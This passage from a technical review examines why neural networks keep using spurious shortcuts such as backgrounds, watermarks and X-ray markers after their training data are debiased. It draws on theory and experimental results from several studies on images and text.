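Edits like those that exposed the markers have since become more realistic. *RoentMod* adds synthetic signs of a chosen disease to X-rays that show none, then measures how existing models respond. Adding one disease also raised the predicted probability of others, which suggests that the models use signs of one condition as a shortcut to another. Some of that rise may be legitimate, because different lung diseases can look alike on an X-ray, and a generator trained on real patients' X-rays may also add traces of a second disease.

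## Why a model can keep a shortcut after its data are debiased

Even the networks trained on the least confounded COVID-19 X-rays produced saliency maps that partly emphasized shortcuts. Those X-rays may still have contained confounds, but the way networks learn can also preserve a shortcut. The cue may still predict the label slightly, or it may be easier to extract than the intended evidence. A network may also have started from weights learned on biased data, or it may use the same neurons to process the cue and the intended evidence. These causes can occur together, and they need different remedies.

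### A weakened cue that still predicts

Debiasing often weakens the association between a cue and the label without removing it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, measured the effect on Waterbirds. They trained ResNet-18 on sets of the same size but changed the share of birds on the unusual background, such as waterbirds on land. The test pictures showed the same birds on both backgrounds, so any difference in accuracy came from the background. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

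| Training birds on the unusual background | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 34 | 94 | 22 |
| 5% | 99 | 78 | 91 | 46 |
| 25% | 99 | 95 | 90 | 74 |
| 50% | 98 | 98 | 83 | 84 |

Raising the share from 5% to 25% removed most of the gap for landbirds but left a 16-point gap for waterbirds. Both gaps disappeared at 50%. This pattern is the sign of leftover correlation, where reliance on the shortcut falls as the association weakens and goes away when the data are balanced.

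If birds are sometimes hard to recognise, a network can improve its accuracy by using a background that predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. More surprisingly, networks also use a cue when another feature gives the right answer every time.

### Why training can prefer a cue to a perfect feature

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, explain this with a linear classifier. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has the form

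$$x=(Bz,\;y,\;\delta).$$

The shortcut $z$ is also +1 or −1 and usually equals the label. The factor $B$ makes it larger than the other features. The second entry is the intended feature, which always equals the label. The remaining entries, $\delta$, are random noise unrelated to the label and make up nearly all of the $d$ features.

The intended feature separates the classes perfectly, so many classifiers get every training example right. Earlier work had established which of them training approaches if gradient descent on the usual log-loss runs for long enough. Call the label times the classifier's output the *margin*. Apart from its overall scale, the final classifier is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The preference for the shortcut follows from comparing two candidates:

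1. **The intended feature alone.** A weight of 1 on this feature gives every example a margin of 1. The sum of squared weights is 1.
2. **The shortcut.** Because the shortcut has size $B$, a weight of only $1/B$ gives a margin of 1 wherever it agrees with the label. This adds just $1/B^2$ to the sum. In the $k$ leftover examples, where the shortcut disagrees with the label, the margin is −1.
3. **Noise to fix the leftover examples.** The noise in one example has a squared length of about $d$. Adding $2/d$ times this noise, multiplied by the label, to the weights raises that example's margin by about 2, from −1 to 1. This adds $(2/d)^2\times d=4/d$ to the sum. Other margins change little, because random vectors with many entries are almost perpendicular.

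The second candidate, with its errors fixed by noise, therefore has a sum of about

$$\frac{1}{B^2}+\frac{4k}{d}.$$

With $B=10$, $d=1{,}000$ and 10 leftover examples, this is 0.05, compared with 1 for the intended feature alone. Small overlaps between the noise vectors raise the figure somewhat, but it stays far below 1. Training therefore favours a classifier that uses the shortcut for most examples and memorises the exceptions.

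Puli and colleagues also rule out mixtures that use the intended feature more than the shortcut. Such a classifier could save weight by using noise too, but it would have to use noise for many more than $k$ examples. Their theorem applies when fewer than a tenth of the examples are leftover, $d$ is large compared with $k$, and $B$ is large compared with $\sqrt{d/k}$. On new examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label, the resulting classifier does no better than guessing.

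In their experiment, the shortcut was right for 90% of 1,000 training examples, with $d=300$ and $B=10$. The linear classifier reached 100% training accuracy but scored under 40% on test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. A small neural network also stayed below 50%. Penalising large weights, a common remedy for memorisation, raised the linear classifier's accuracy to only about 50% in a similar test, and stronger penalties lowered it.

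The theorem does not strictly cover this experiment, because the constants in the published proof require $d$ to be more than five million times the number of leftover examples. Training also approaches its final classifier very slowly, so the result may partly reflect how quickly the classifier learned the larger feature. The proof is more useful as evidence that the preference can arise than as an estimate of how strong it is in practice.

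Giving a rare example 2.5 times the weight changes how training proceeds, but every example still needs a margin of at least 1. So if training continues long after the network fits all its data, reweighting leads to the same classifier as no reweighting. Undersampling can lead to a different one because it removes examples, although a smaller dataset is easier to memorise. Researchers can check for this problem by comparing training and test accuracy on examples where the cue and label disagree. Near-perfect training accuracy with poor test accuracy suggests that the network has memorised the exceptions.

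### How far the margin explanation goes

If large margins cause the problem, limiting them should help. Puli and colleagues tried four loss functions that penalise overly large margins. On Waterbirds, these raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 71% to between 76% and 81%. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, accuracy rose from 73% to between 79% and 83%. These are averages over only two seeds, but every loss function helped on both datasets.

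Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that margins are only part of the explanation. They analysed linear networks trained to minimise squared error, which does not push margins ever higher. Their examples form clusters, with large clusters where the cue agrees with the label and small ones where it disagrees. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the weight in the direction of a cluster has the size

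$$w=\frac{\pi\,\|\mu\|}{\sigma^2+\pi\,\|\mu\|^2},$$

where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\|\mu\|$ the distance of its centre from zero, and $\sigma^2$ the variance within clusters.

Suppose there are two large and two small clusters, with $\|\mu\|=1$ and $\sigma^2=1$. If the cue agrees with the label in 95% of examples, each large cluster holds 47.5% of the data and each small one holds 2.5%. Each large cluster then has a weight of 0.32 and each small one 0.024, a ratio of 13. If debiasing lowers the agreement to 75%, the ratio is still about 2.5. With almost no variation within clusters ($\sigma^2=0.001$), the ratio is only 1.04 even at 95% agreement. The imbalance matters much more when examples within a cluster vary a lot, as real photographs do.

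Lim and colleagues also prove that a linear network trained with a very strong penalty on its output reaches the same decision boundary as one trained with squared error. So limiting margins can reduce reliance on a shortcut without removing it, which is consistent with the accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA.

In both of these linear models, the intended evidence was as simple as the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a harder rule, in which the label depends on whether two inputs differ. Neither input alone predicts the label, but a third input, the shortcut, usually matches it. They proved that a network with one hidden layer learns the shortcut first. If the shortcut is almost always right, the network then misclassifies nearly every example where the shortcut is wrong, even with enough data to learn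 the intended rule if the shortcut were absent. Once the network uses the shortcut to classify examples correctly and confidently, those examples barely change its weights, so training does little to teach it anything else.

When the shortcut was wrong more often, simulated networks eventually learned the intended rule but also kept the shortcut. In a simplified model of one neuron, the intended rule grows about five times faster when the shortcut is wrong in 20% of examples than when it is wrong in 1%. Stopping training early could therefore undo some of the benefit of partly debiased data.

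Choosing between trained models by their accuracy on held-out data can also preserve a shortcut. If those data contain the correlation that debiasing missed, the most accurate model may be one that uses it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and error on test data from the same distribution as the training data.

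### A cue that is easy to extract

A network can also rely on a feature more than its link with the label justifies. To study this, Hermann and colleagues varied each feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right class) separately from its availability. They could make a feature more available by amplifying it, or less available by passing it through several random non-linear layers before the network received it. Networks relied more on features that had passed through fewer of these layers.

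Their theory predicts that a wide network with one hidden layer is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$. Here $a_i$ is the signal strength of feature $i$, and $\mu_i$ is defined so that the feature predicts the label correctly with probability $\Phi(\mu_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a core feature that is correct 90% of the time, $\mu$ is 1.28. A shortcut that is correct 75% of the time has a $\mu$ of 0.67, so it dominates if its signal is more than 1.9 times as strong as the core feature's. At 60%, its signal must be more than 5.1 times as strong. At 50%, $\mu$ is zero, so the shortcut cannot dominate however strong its signal is.

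Partial debiasing may therefore be enough for a faint cue but not for a conspicuous one. The rule predicts which feature the network favours, but not how strongly. It also depends on several approximations, and its sensitivity measure detects only a very subtle difference.

Hermann and colleagues tested the idea on photographs by training ResNet-18 on Waterbirds. The bird indicated the right class 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, the model's accuracy on pictures where the bird and background indicated different classes fell much faster than a statistically optimal classifier's would.

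In further tests, they kept the bird's predictivity at 99%, varied the background's again, and made the background less available by enlarging the bird, blanking out parts of the background, removing its colour, blurring it or adding noise. They did at least 500 training runs for each kind of change. The networks generally relied more on the bird when the background was smaller or less clear. Enlarging the bird also makes it easier to recognise, so changes to the background alone are better evidence.

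Attribution maps were consistent with these results. The researchers compared a network trained on pictures with small birds (a size setting of 40%) with one trained on pictures with large birds (80%). On the same test pictures, four attribution methods mostly highlighted the background for the first network and the bird for the second. Visual salience cannot explain this difference because the pictures were identical, but chance could, because the comparison used only two networks and a few examples.

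Lim and colleagues later measured availability in real datasets as how closely a set of labels matches the patterns a network learns fastest. For a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, labels based on the shortcut scored higher than the correct labels. This support is not fully independent, because the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions. In a cleaner test on handwritten digits, a patch in the corner became more available as they enlarged it from one pixel to 49.

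If this mechanism is at work, the model's reliance on the cue changes with the cue's appearance, even when its link with the label stays the same. Researchers can test this by fading or shrinking the watermark in every training picture that has it, then retraining the model. If reliance on the original watermark falls, availability was part of the problem. Fading the cue may also be a practical remedy when there are too few examples to balance the data.

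### Fine-tuning a biased network

Unlike retraining from scratch, fine-tuning on debiased data starts from the old network's weights, so the model can keep a shortcut it would not have learned from the new data alone.

A linear classifier shows why. For an example with error $e$, gradient descent changes the weight on a cue by

$$\Delta w_c=\eta\,e\,x_c,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $x_c$ the strength of the cue in that example. If the cue is absent, $x_c$ is zero and the weight does not move. A classifier that starts with no weight on the cue stays that way, while one that starts with a large weight keeps it. In a deep network, the weights that detect the cue usually detect other things too, so fine-tuning can alter them indirectly. But nothing in cue-free data specifically corrects the network's response to the cue.

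*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* gives an example. The first round of training used chest X-rays with symbols that usually matched the diagnoses. The researchers trained one convolutional neural network (CNN) to predict the diagnoses and another of the same design with CLIP, a method that matches images to text, in this case radiology reports. They then fine-tuned both on about 2,200 X-rays without symbols, for 100 passes at a tenth of the original learning rate.

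The table gives the average AUROC over five diagnoses. In the last column, the symbols appeared only on X-rays without the corresponding diagnosis.

| Network | No symbols | Symbols on positive cases | Symbols on negative cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN trained with symbols | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The same CNN after fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| CLIP trained with symbols | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
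| The same CLIP network after fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| CNN trained and fine-tuned without symbols | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Fine-tuning hardly changed the CNN's reliance on the symbols. A test on ordinary X-rays would not have revealed this, because the CNN scored a respectable 0.81 on them. Fine-tuning reduced the CLIP network's reliance much more, but the network still did worse with misleading symbols than with none.

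The researchers suggest that matching images to detailed reports makes a network less likely to use symbols that the reports do not mention. That may well be true, since the CLIP network relied on the symbols somewhat less even before fine-tuning. But the comparison after fine-tuning was not quite fair, because the CLIP network received a new classification layer trained only on clean X-rays, while the CNN kept its old one. Giving the CNN a new classification layer too would show how much of CLIP's advantage came from its training method.

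The researchers also made saliency maps by averaging Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of each X-ray. When the symbols were present, the CNN's maps seemed to highlight only them, while the CLIP network's maps changed much less. However, the researchers made all the maps before fine-tuning, so the maps cannot show whether clean data changed what the networks used.

The CNN trained without symbols shows that the network design did not cause the shortcut, but that CNN was also trained on far more clean data than the fine-tuned one. To test more reliably whether a shortcut was inherited, researchers can train one network from scratch and fine-tune the biased network on the same debiased examples, then add the cue to test images. If only the fine-tuned network responds to the cue, it inherited the shortcut.

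Cue-free data are probably a poor choice for this kind of fine-tuning. With a balanced set that includes the cue in both classes, a model using the old shortcut would make errors, and training to correct them would tend to weaken the shortcut. The X-ray study did not test this.

Starting from a network trained on other data can sometimes help. Hermann and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and taught only a new final layer to classify Waterbirds. They concluded that the earlier training helped the network cope with changes in the background. But ImageNet contains a watermark shortcut of its own, so a network trained on it is not a neutral starting point for every task.

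### Neurons that mix the cue with the evidence

Some debiasing methods retrain only the network's last layer, which combines the internal features into an answer. Deep feature reweighting, the best-known example, retrains that layer on data in which every combination of cue and label is equally common. It assumes that the network has already learned the intended evidence but gives it too little weight.

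Le and colleagues examined what this leaves behind. For each neuron just before the last layer, they made Grad-CAM maps of 50 training pictures and kept only the strongly highlighted areas. If $H_j$ is the highlighted area in picture $j$ and $M_j$ the area of the cue, the neuron's *spurious score* is

$$s=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{|H_j\cap M_j|}{|H_j|},$$

the average share of the highlighted area that lies on the cue. They used Waterbirds and skin lesion pictures from ISIC, in which coloured patches appeared beside 47% of the benign training lesions and none of the malignant ones. The table compares networks before and after deep feature reweighting:

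| Dataset and network | Worst-group accuracy, before | Worst-group accuracy, after | Average spurious score, before | Average spurious score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet-18 | 37% | 71% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-18 | 46% | 82% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ISIC, vision transformer | 16% | 76% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Waterbirds, vision transformer | 66% | 86% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Worst-group accuracy rose sharply, although the neurons still highlighted the cue about as much as before. On ISIC, the method had set 80% of ResNet-18's last-layer weights to zero without targeting the neurons with high scores. Le and colleagues conclude that reweighting changes how neurons work together without eliminating the shortcut.

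This is right about what the network encodes, but the output may no longer depend on the cue. If one neuron responds to both the lesion and the patch, and another only to the patch, the last layer can use the second as a suppressor to cancel the patch's effect on the output, even though both neurons highlight it. Adding patches to test pictures and measuring the change in output would show whether the output still depends on them. The cancellation may also fail for a patch of a new colour or size, which might affect the two neurons differently.

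Removing a shortcut by switching off neurons is difficult. Switching off the ResNet-18 neurons with scores above 0.7 on ISIC raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%. Many of the remaining neurons had intermediate scores and highlighted the lesion in some images and the patch in others. The vision transformers had few neurons devoted to the patch, and some of their internal components linked the lesion and the patch directly.

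In another experiment, the researchers looked for connections throughout ResNet-18 that handled the patch. They left the trained weights unchanged and learned which 80% to keep, using training data that excluded pictures of benign lesions with patches. Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose from 37% to about 45%, but accuracy on those without one fell from 57% to 49%. The removed connections had apparently also carried useful information about cancer. Such losses on pictures without the cue are a sign of entanglement, although removing a fifth of a network's weights could also damage its performance generally.

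Pruning the whole network can work better. PruSC removed 48% of ResNet-18's weights, raised worst-group accuracy on ISIC to 73%, and lowered the average spurious score from 0.40 to 0.18. Deep feature reweighting reached about the same accuracy, so the much lower spurious score brought little measurable benefit on this test.

The score can be too low or too high. Le and colleagues show a neuron that seemed to respond to the edge of a patch but scored low because its highlighted area barely overlapped the patch. On Waterbirds, the background probably covers more than half of most pictures, so a neuron that responded equally to bird and background could score higher than the ResNet-18 average of 0.45. Comparing scores before and after reweighting is therefore more informative than any single score.

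How much the cue and the evidence mix probably depends on the network and the data. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the neurons split into separate groups, one for the shortcut and one for the intended rule, and the second group grew as the shortcut became less reliable. Reweighting the last layer should work well when the groups are separate. But when the shortcut was almost always right, the network largely failed to learn the intended rule, and a new last layer cannot use evidence that the earlier layers do not supply.

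## How often debiased data leave the dependence in place

There is no single figure for how often a shortcut survives a change to the training data, because some researchers count datasets while others count classes, groups of pictures or debiasing methods, and they measure reliance in different ways. In most of their experiments, changing the data reduced reliance on the targeted cue, but often some reliance remained, or the model did worse when a different cue was misleading.

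### Rebalancing medical images

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) tested rebalancing on three datasets, each with one known confound. The first task was to separate low handwritten digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), with stroke thickness as the confound. The second was to detect fluid around the lungs on CheXpert X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confound. The third was to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, on eye scans, where the confound was an artificial filter that removed a narrow band of detail.

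In the training data, the confound agreed with the label in 95% of pictures. To rebalance them, the researchers repeated pictures from the rare combinations. They then tested the networks on a balanced set and on an inverted set, in which 95% of pictures showed a combination that had been rare in training. A network that ignores the confound should score about the same on both. The table gives the average AUROC over five training runs:

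| Dataset | Ordinary training, balanced test | Ordinary training, inverted test | Rebalanced training, balanced test | Rebalanced training, inverted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Eye scans | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Rebalancing closed the gap between the two tests for digits, and cut it from 0.33 to 0.04 for X-rays and from 0.18 to 0.06 for eye scans. The remaining gaps could be due to chance, since the inverted scores had standard deviations of 0.05 for X-rays and 0.09 for eye scans.

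After rebalancing, the networks still encoded the confound. Müller and Berens had reserved two internal features for the main task and two for the confound, and tested whether the main-task features also predicted the confound. They predicted stroke thickness with 84% accuracy, sex with 67% and the filter with 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a penalty that made the two pairs of features statistically independent lowered these figures to between 52% and 55%. The penalty barely changed the inverted AUROC for digits and X-rays, but raised it from 0.90 to 0.98 for eye scans. So the leftover information did little harm in two datasets and may have done some in the third.

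The researchers also varied how often the confound agreed with the label. For digits, no method did much better than ordinary training until agreement exceeded 85%. At 95%, most methods raised the inverted AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10, and at 98%, rebalancing raised it by about 0.25 to 0.30. For eye scans, gains appeared at around 90% to 93% and reached 0.4 to 0.5 for the best methods at 98%. For the X-rays, rebalancing already helped at 70% to 85%.

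If an ordinary network hardly uses a cue, rebalancing has little reliance to remove, so a small gain at moderate correlation does not mean that it failed. The X-rays probably differ because fluid is harder to recognise than a digit, so even a fairly unreliable cue is worth using.

### Small changes to the data

A weak change to a dataset can leave most of the confound in place. Hinns and Martens drew both their more biased and less biased pictures from BAR (Biased Action Recognition), whose training pictures show each activity in its usual setting. They made the less biased training set by adding some of BAR's test pictures, which show the activities in other settings.

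The person had more importance in the less biased network's saliency maps, but ranked first in only one of the six charts that Hinns and Martens show (climbing, diving and fishing for each of two networks), and parts of the background remained influential. This is unsurprising, since BAR has 163 training pictures of fishing and only 42 test pictures. Adding every test picture would still have left the usual setting in about 80% of the fishing pictures, 76% of the climbing pictures and 77% of the diving pictures. The maps are therefore consistent with a network that still relies on the background because the background still predicts the activity.

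Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, tried an even smaller change. They fine-tuned biased networks on 10 or 20 pictures from which they had removed the cue. They then compared accuracy on pictures with and without the cue, which should be equal if the network ignores it. The table shows by how many percentage points accuracy was higher with the cue:

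| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | After 10 cleaned pictures | After 20 cleaned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 5.6 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 26.0 | 21.0 | 11.5 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reduced reliance on the cue only marginally and could widen the gap between accuracy with the cue and accuracy without it. On CIFAR-10, the gap widened because accuracy without the cue fell from 94% to 89%, while accuracy with it stayed near 100%. This looks more like damage to the network's ability to recognise the object than a new preference for the cue. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by about 17 points both with and without the cue. The ImageNet percentages are consistent with a test set of 48 pictures, in which a gap of 10.4 points would be five pictures.

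The skin lesion result is better than this conclusion suggests. The cue was again the coloured patches, which the researchers covered with skin from elsewhere in the same image. Fine-tuning on 20 of these edited images removed more than half of the gap, but accuracy on images without patches also fell, from 61.5% to 53%. Le and colleagues got a clearer improvement on ISIC by retraining a network's last layer on balanced data.

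Yang and colleagues compared fine-tuning with their own method, which edits the weights of selected layers so that a picture with the cue produces the same internal features as its cleaned version. Their method reduced the gap on skin lesions to 1.5 points using 10 cleaned pictures. The comparison shows that fine-tuning a biased network on a few clean examples works poorly, but it provides little evidence about retraining on a fully cleaned dataset.

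### Another cue takes over

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* introduces UrbanCars, a dataset for studying several shortcuts at once. A network has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture shows a car pasted onto an urban or country background, with another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside it. The background and the object each match the car's type in 95% of training pictures, independently of each other, so both fail to match in only 0.25%.

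The next table shows the researchers' results after they balanced the data by undersampling. The last three columns give the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both cues were misleading. A negative number is a gain.

| Training data balanced by | Accuracy with the usual mix of cues | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cue | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
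| Background | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Both cues | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

Balancing by the background removed the drop caused by a misleading background but more than tripled the drop caused by a misleading object. Balancing by the object had the opposite effect. Lost data may explain some of this, since undersampling by one cue keeps only about 10% of the pictures. But a method that keeps every picture and gives more weight to the groups the network classifies worst had the same problem. When it had labels only for the background, the drop for misleading objects rose from about 11 points to 27.

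The researchers tested four methods that use cue labels, first with only background labels and then with only object labels. The drop for the unlabelled cue grew in all eight tests. With labels for both cues, all four methods reduced every drop. However, undersampling by both cues kept only about 1% of the pictures.

### Why one group can get worse

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this pattern with a simplified linear model. Each feature has a strength of $s=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is how often it indicates the right class in training. Balancing a cue reduces its strength to zero. Whether the model gets a group of pictures right depends on

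$$M=s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{\text{helpful cues}}s_j-\sum_{\text{misleading cues}}s_j ,$$

where the sums include only cues that remain unbalanced. The answer is right if $M$ is positive.

Suppose the car's shape indicates the right class 85% of the time, so its strength is 1.73. The background and the object each indicate it 95% of the time, so each has a strength of 2.94. For a picture with a misleading object and a helpful background, $M$ is 1.73 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 1.73, and the model is right. Balancing the background removes the term that cancelled out the misleading object, so $M$ falls to 1.73 − 2.94 = −1.21, and the model is wrong.

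If both cues are misleading, balancing the background raises $M$ from −4.15 to −1.21, so the answer is still wrong, but by less. In this model, balancing another cue never makes the worst group worse, even when it harms other groups. Consistent with this prediction, accuracy on UrbanCars pictures with two misleading cues rose in all eight tests with labels for one cue.

The example also shows that a growing drop in accuracy does not prove that a network relies more on the other cue. The object's strength was 2.94 before and after balancing, so swapping the object would change the model's log-odds by the same amount in both cases. Real networks may well rely on it more after balancing, but measuring this requires swapping the object in test pictures.

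Alavi also tested networks on pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial cues, such as a coloured tint or a border. Randomising four of the cues in the training data lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four could mislead. Across the 15 possible combinations of misleading cues, accuracy fell significantly in 11 and rose in none. So a network that learns to ignore some cues can still rely on others.

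### Counts that exaggerate the problem

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* also reports 12 tests on UrbanCars of methods that use no cue labels, but these results are less convincing than those of the eight tests with labels. The drop for the background or the object grew in nine of the 12 tests, but three of these increases were under one percentage point. If the methods had no real effect and each drop were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, at least one of the two would still rise in nine of 12 tests on average.

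Other increases were too large to dismiss. Just Train Twice (JTT) first trains a network briefly, then gives more weight to the pictures it got wrong and trains again. With one pass through the data in the first stage, JTT reduced the background drop from 15 points to 8 but raised the object drop from 11 to 13. With two passes, the object drop fell to 5 and the background drop rose to 23. The results probably differed because the network learns the background first in ordinary training. After one pass, its answers matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61% of the time, but after two passes both figures were about 71%.

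The researchers also studied a natural shortcut in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. They made a test set called ImageNet-W by adding a similar watermark to every validation picture. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76% on the original pictures to 49% on ImageNet-W.

All 12 methods tested on ImageNet worsened at least one of five measures of reliance on watermarks, texture or backgrounds. But if the measures varied independently, a method that did nothing would worsen at least one by chance about 97% of the time. One measure uses only 50 pictures of cartons, so a rise from 30 to 32 points reflects a changed result on a single picture.

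One of those 12 failures was a fairly successful data change. The researchers added watermarks to random training pictures and retrained the network's last layer. This reduced the loss of accuracy on watermarked pictures from 25.4 points to 5.8, with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. It was counted as a failure because a measure of reliance on backgrounds rose from 5.19 to 5.34 points.

Collecting more pictures did not remove the watermark shortcut. CLIP models trained on between 400 million and two billion web pictures were still 12 to 16 percentage points more accurate at recognising the cartons when the watermark was present. The researchers found carton pictures with similar watermarks in one of the training collections.

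### Hidden cues in text

Language models can also switch cues. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six tasks in which a model compares two sequences of numbers or two sentences. They added one cue that the debiasing targeted and another that it did not. In the synonym task, for example, the model had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing when one ended in "sickness" and the other in "illness". The targeted cue was the choice of verb, and the untargeted cue was whether both sentences began with the same phrase.

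One of their methods weighted each training example by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that a model using only the targeted cue gives to the right label. If the cue predicts the right label for 90% of examples, those examples get a weight of 0.1 and the rest get 0.9, so both groups have the same total weight.

The table shows how often BERT's answers agreed with each cue before and after reweighting. A value of 0.5 means the cue had no influence. The last column gives accuracy on examples without either cue. All figures are averages over five seeds.

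| Task | Targeted cue | Hidden cue | Accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 95% → 94% |
| Compare two sums | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.90 | 83% → 80% |
| Test divisibility of sums | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 1.00 | 50% → 50% |
| Recognise synonyms | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 68% → 67% |
| Apply "and" and "or" | 0.85 → 0.49 | 0.64 → 0.90 | 100% → 100% |
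| Use common sense | 0.92 → 0.47 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50% → 51% |

In all six tasks, reweighting removed the targeted cue's influence and increased the hidden cue's influence. Training the model alongside a biased one had the same effect, but making the model less confident on biased examples increased the hidden cue's influence in only three tasks. Experiments with DeBERTa-large, a newer model, led to the same conclusions.

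In the divisibility and common-sense tasks, BERT did no better than guessing without a cue, so it could use only the hidden cue. BERT had learned the intended rule in the "and" and "or" task, which it solved almost perfectly without cues, but it still followed the hidden cue 90% of the time.

In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues included only the targeted cue. Reweighting again removed its influence in all six tasks, but accuracy on examples without the cue clearly improved in only one task, comparing two numbers, where it rose from 87% to 96%. They also filtered out every example with the targeted cue. In the synonym task, when some labels were wrong, the filtered model relied on the hidden cue more than models debiased in any other way.

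These results come from artificial tasks. On ordinary text, Ravuru and Srivastava's balanced retraining also removed only part of BERT's reliance on surface patterns. Alavi rewrote natural language inference examples in 12 ways to break up such patterns, and accuracy on the HANS test rose only from 59.0% to 64.7%. HANS scores can also reflect difficulty with the task itself, so they don't measure how much reliance remained.

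Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that stronger debiasing made the bias easier to detect in a language model's internal activations, but this does not mean that the model's answers depended on it more. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four ways of reducing social bias in ten already trained language models. Reducing one bias frequently worsened others, but none of the methods changed the training data.

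### Treating several shortcuts at once

Last Layer Ensemble, a remedy for known shortcuts proposed in the UrbanCars paper, alters training pictures in several ways, such as swapping backgrounds or objects between classes, and trains a separate final layer for each kind of alteration. Another layer estimates which kind of alteration a new picture resembles and weights the other layers' predictions accordingly. This reduced the drop in accuracy to 2.1 points for a misleading background, 2.7 for a misleading object and 5.9 for both. Accuracy with the usual mix of cues stayed at 96.7%, compared with 71.1% for undersampling by both cues.

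*MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is meant to work when the shortcuts are unknown. The method first trains a network with an extra penalty for confident mistakes. A second network then learns to imitate the first while a random 10% to 20% of the positions it attends to are hidden, which makes it harder to concentrate on one region.

MiMu was tested on photographs from nine broad classes, with a different watermark for each class. None of nine earlier methods raised accuracy by more than 0.6 percentage points when the test pictures had misleading backgrounds, watermarks or both. MiMu raised it by 3.1 points for backgrounds, 6.8 for watermarks and 4.5 for both, so reducing its reliance on one shortcut did not increase its reliance on the other. Its accuracy was still only 79% to 80% on these pictures, compared with 98% on ordinary ones. Some of that gap may exist because the altered pictures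 look unnatural.

The results on text were more mixed. In one task, models had to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and the questions in each test pair shared most of their words. MiMu raised accuracy on pairs with different meanings from 23% to 55%, but lowered it on pairs with the same meaning from 85% to 70%. Part of the apparent improvement therefore came from answering "different" more often.

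### When changing the data worked

The clearest successes come from experiments in which researchers knew every important cue and could change it exactly. In a smaller version of Alavi's cat-and-dog experiment, four artificial cues each matched the label 95% of the time. An ordinary network scored 99% on similar pictures but 0% on the worst group. After Alavi randomised all four cues in every training picture, accuracy on the worst group rose to 71%, close to the limit of about 73% for a network using the animals alone. Changing a randomised cue in a test picture had only about 2% of the effect on the network's output that changing an unrandomised cue had.

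The result was even better when the intended evidence was easier to learn. In bird photographs with two cues, the background and a watermark, randomising both raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 98.2%. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose from 20% to 94%. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, whereas the cat-and-dog network was trained from scratch.

Balancing the data also removed the accuracy gaps in Clark and colleagues' watermark study and on Waterbirds. Collecting COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays from the same hospitals (Dataset III) improved accuracy at other hospitals.

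Successful changes to datasets broke the link between cue and label almost completely and left enough pictures for a model to learn the intended evidence. They also covered the other strong cues, or were made to data that had none. Alavi's model suggests that not every cue has to be covered. If the intended evidence is stronger than all the remaining cues combined, a trained classifier gets every group right, although it still relies partly on those cues.

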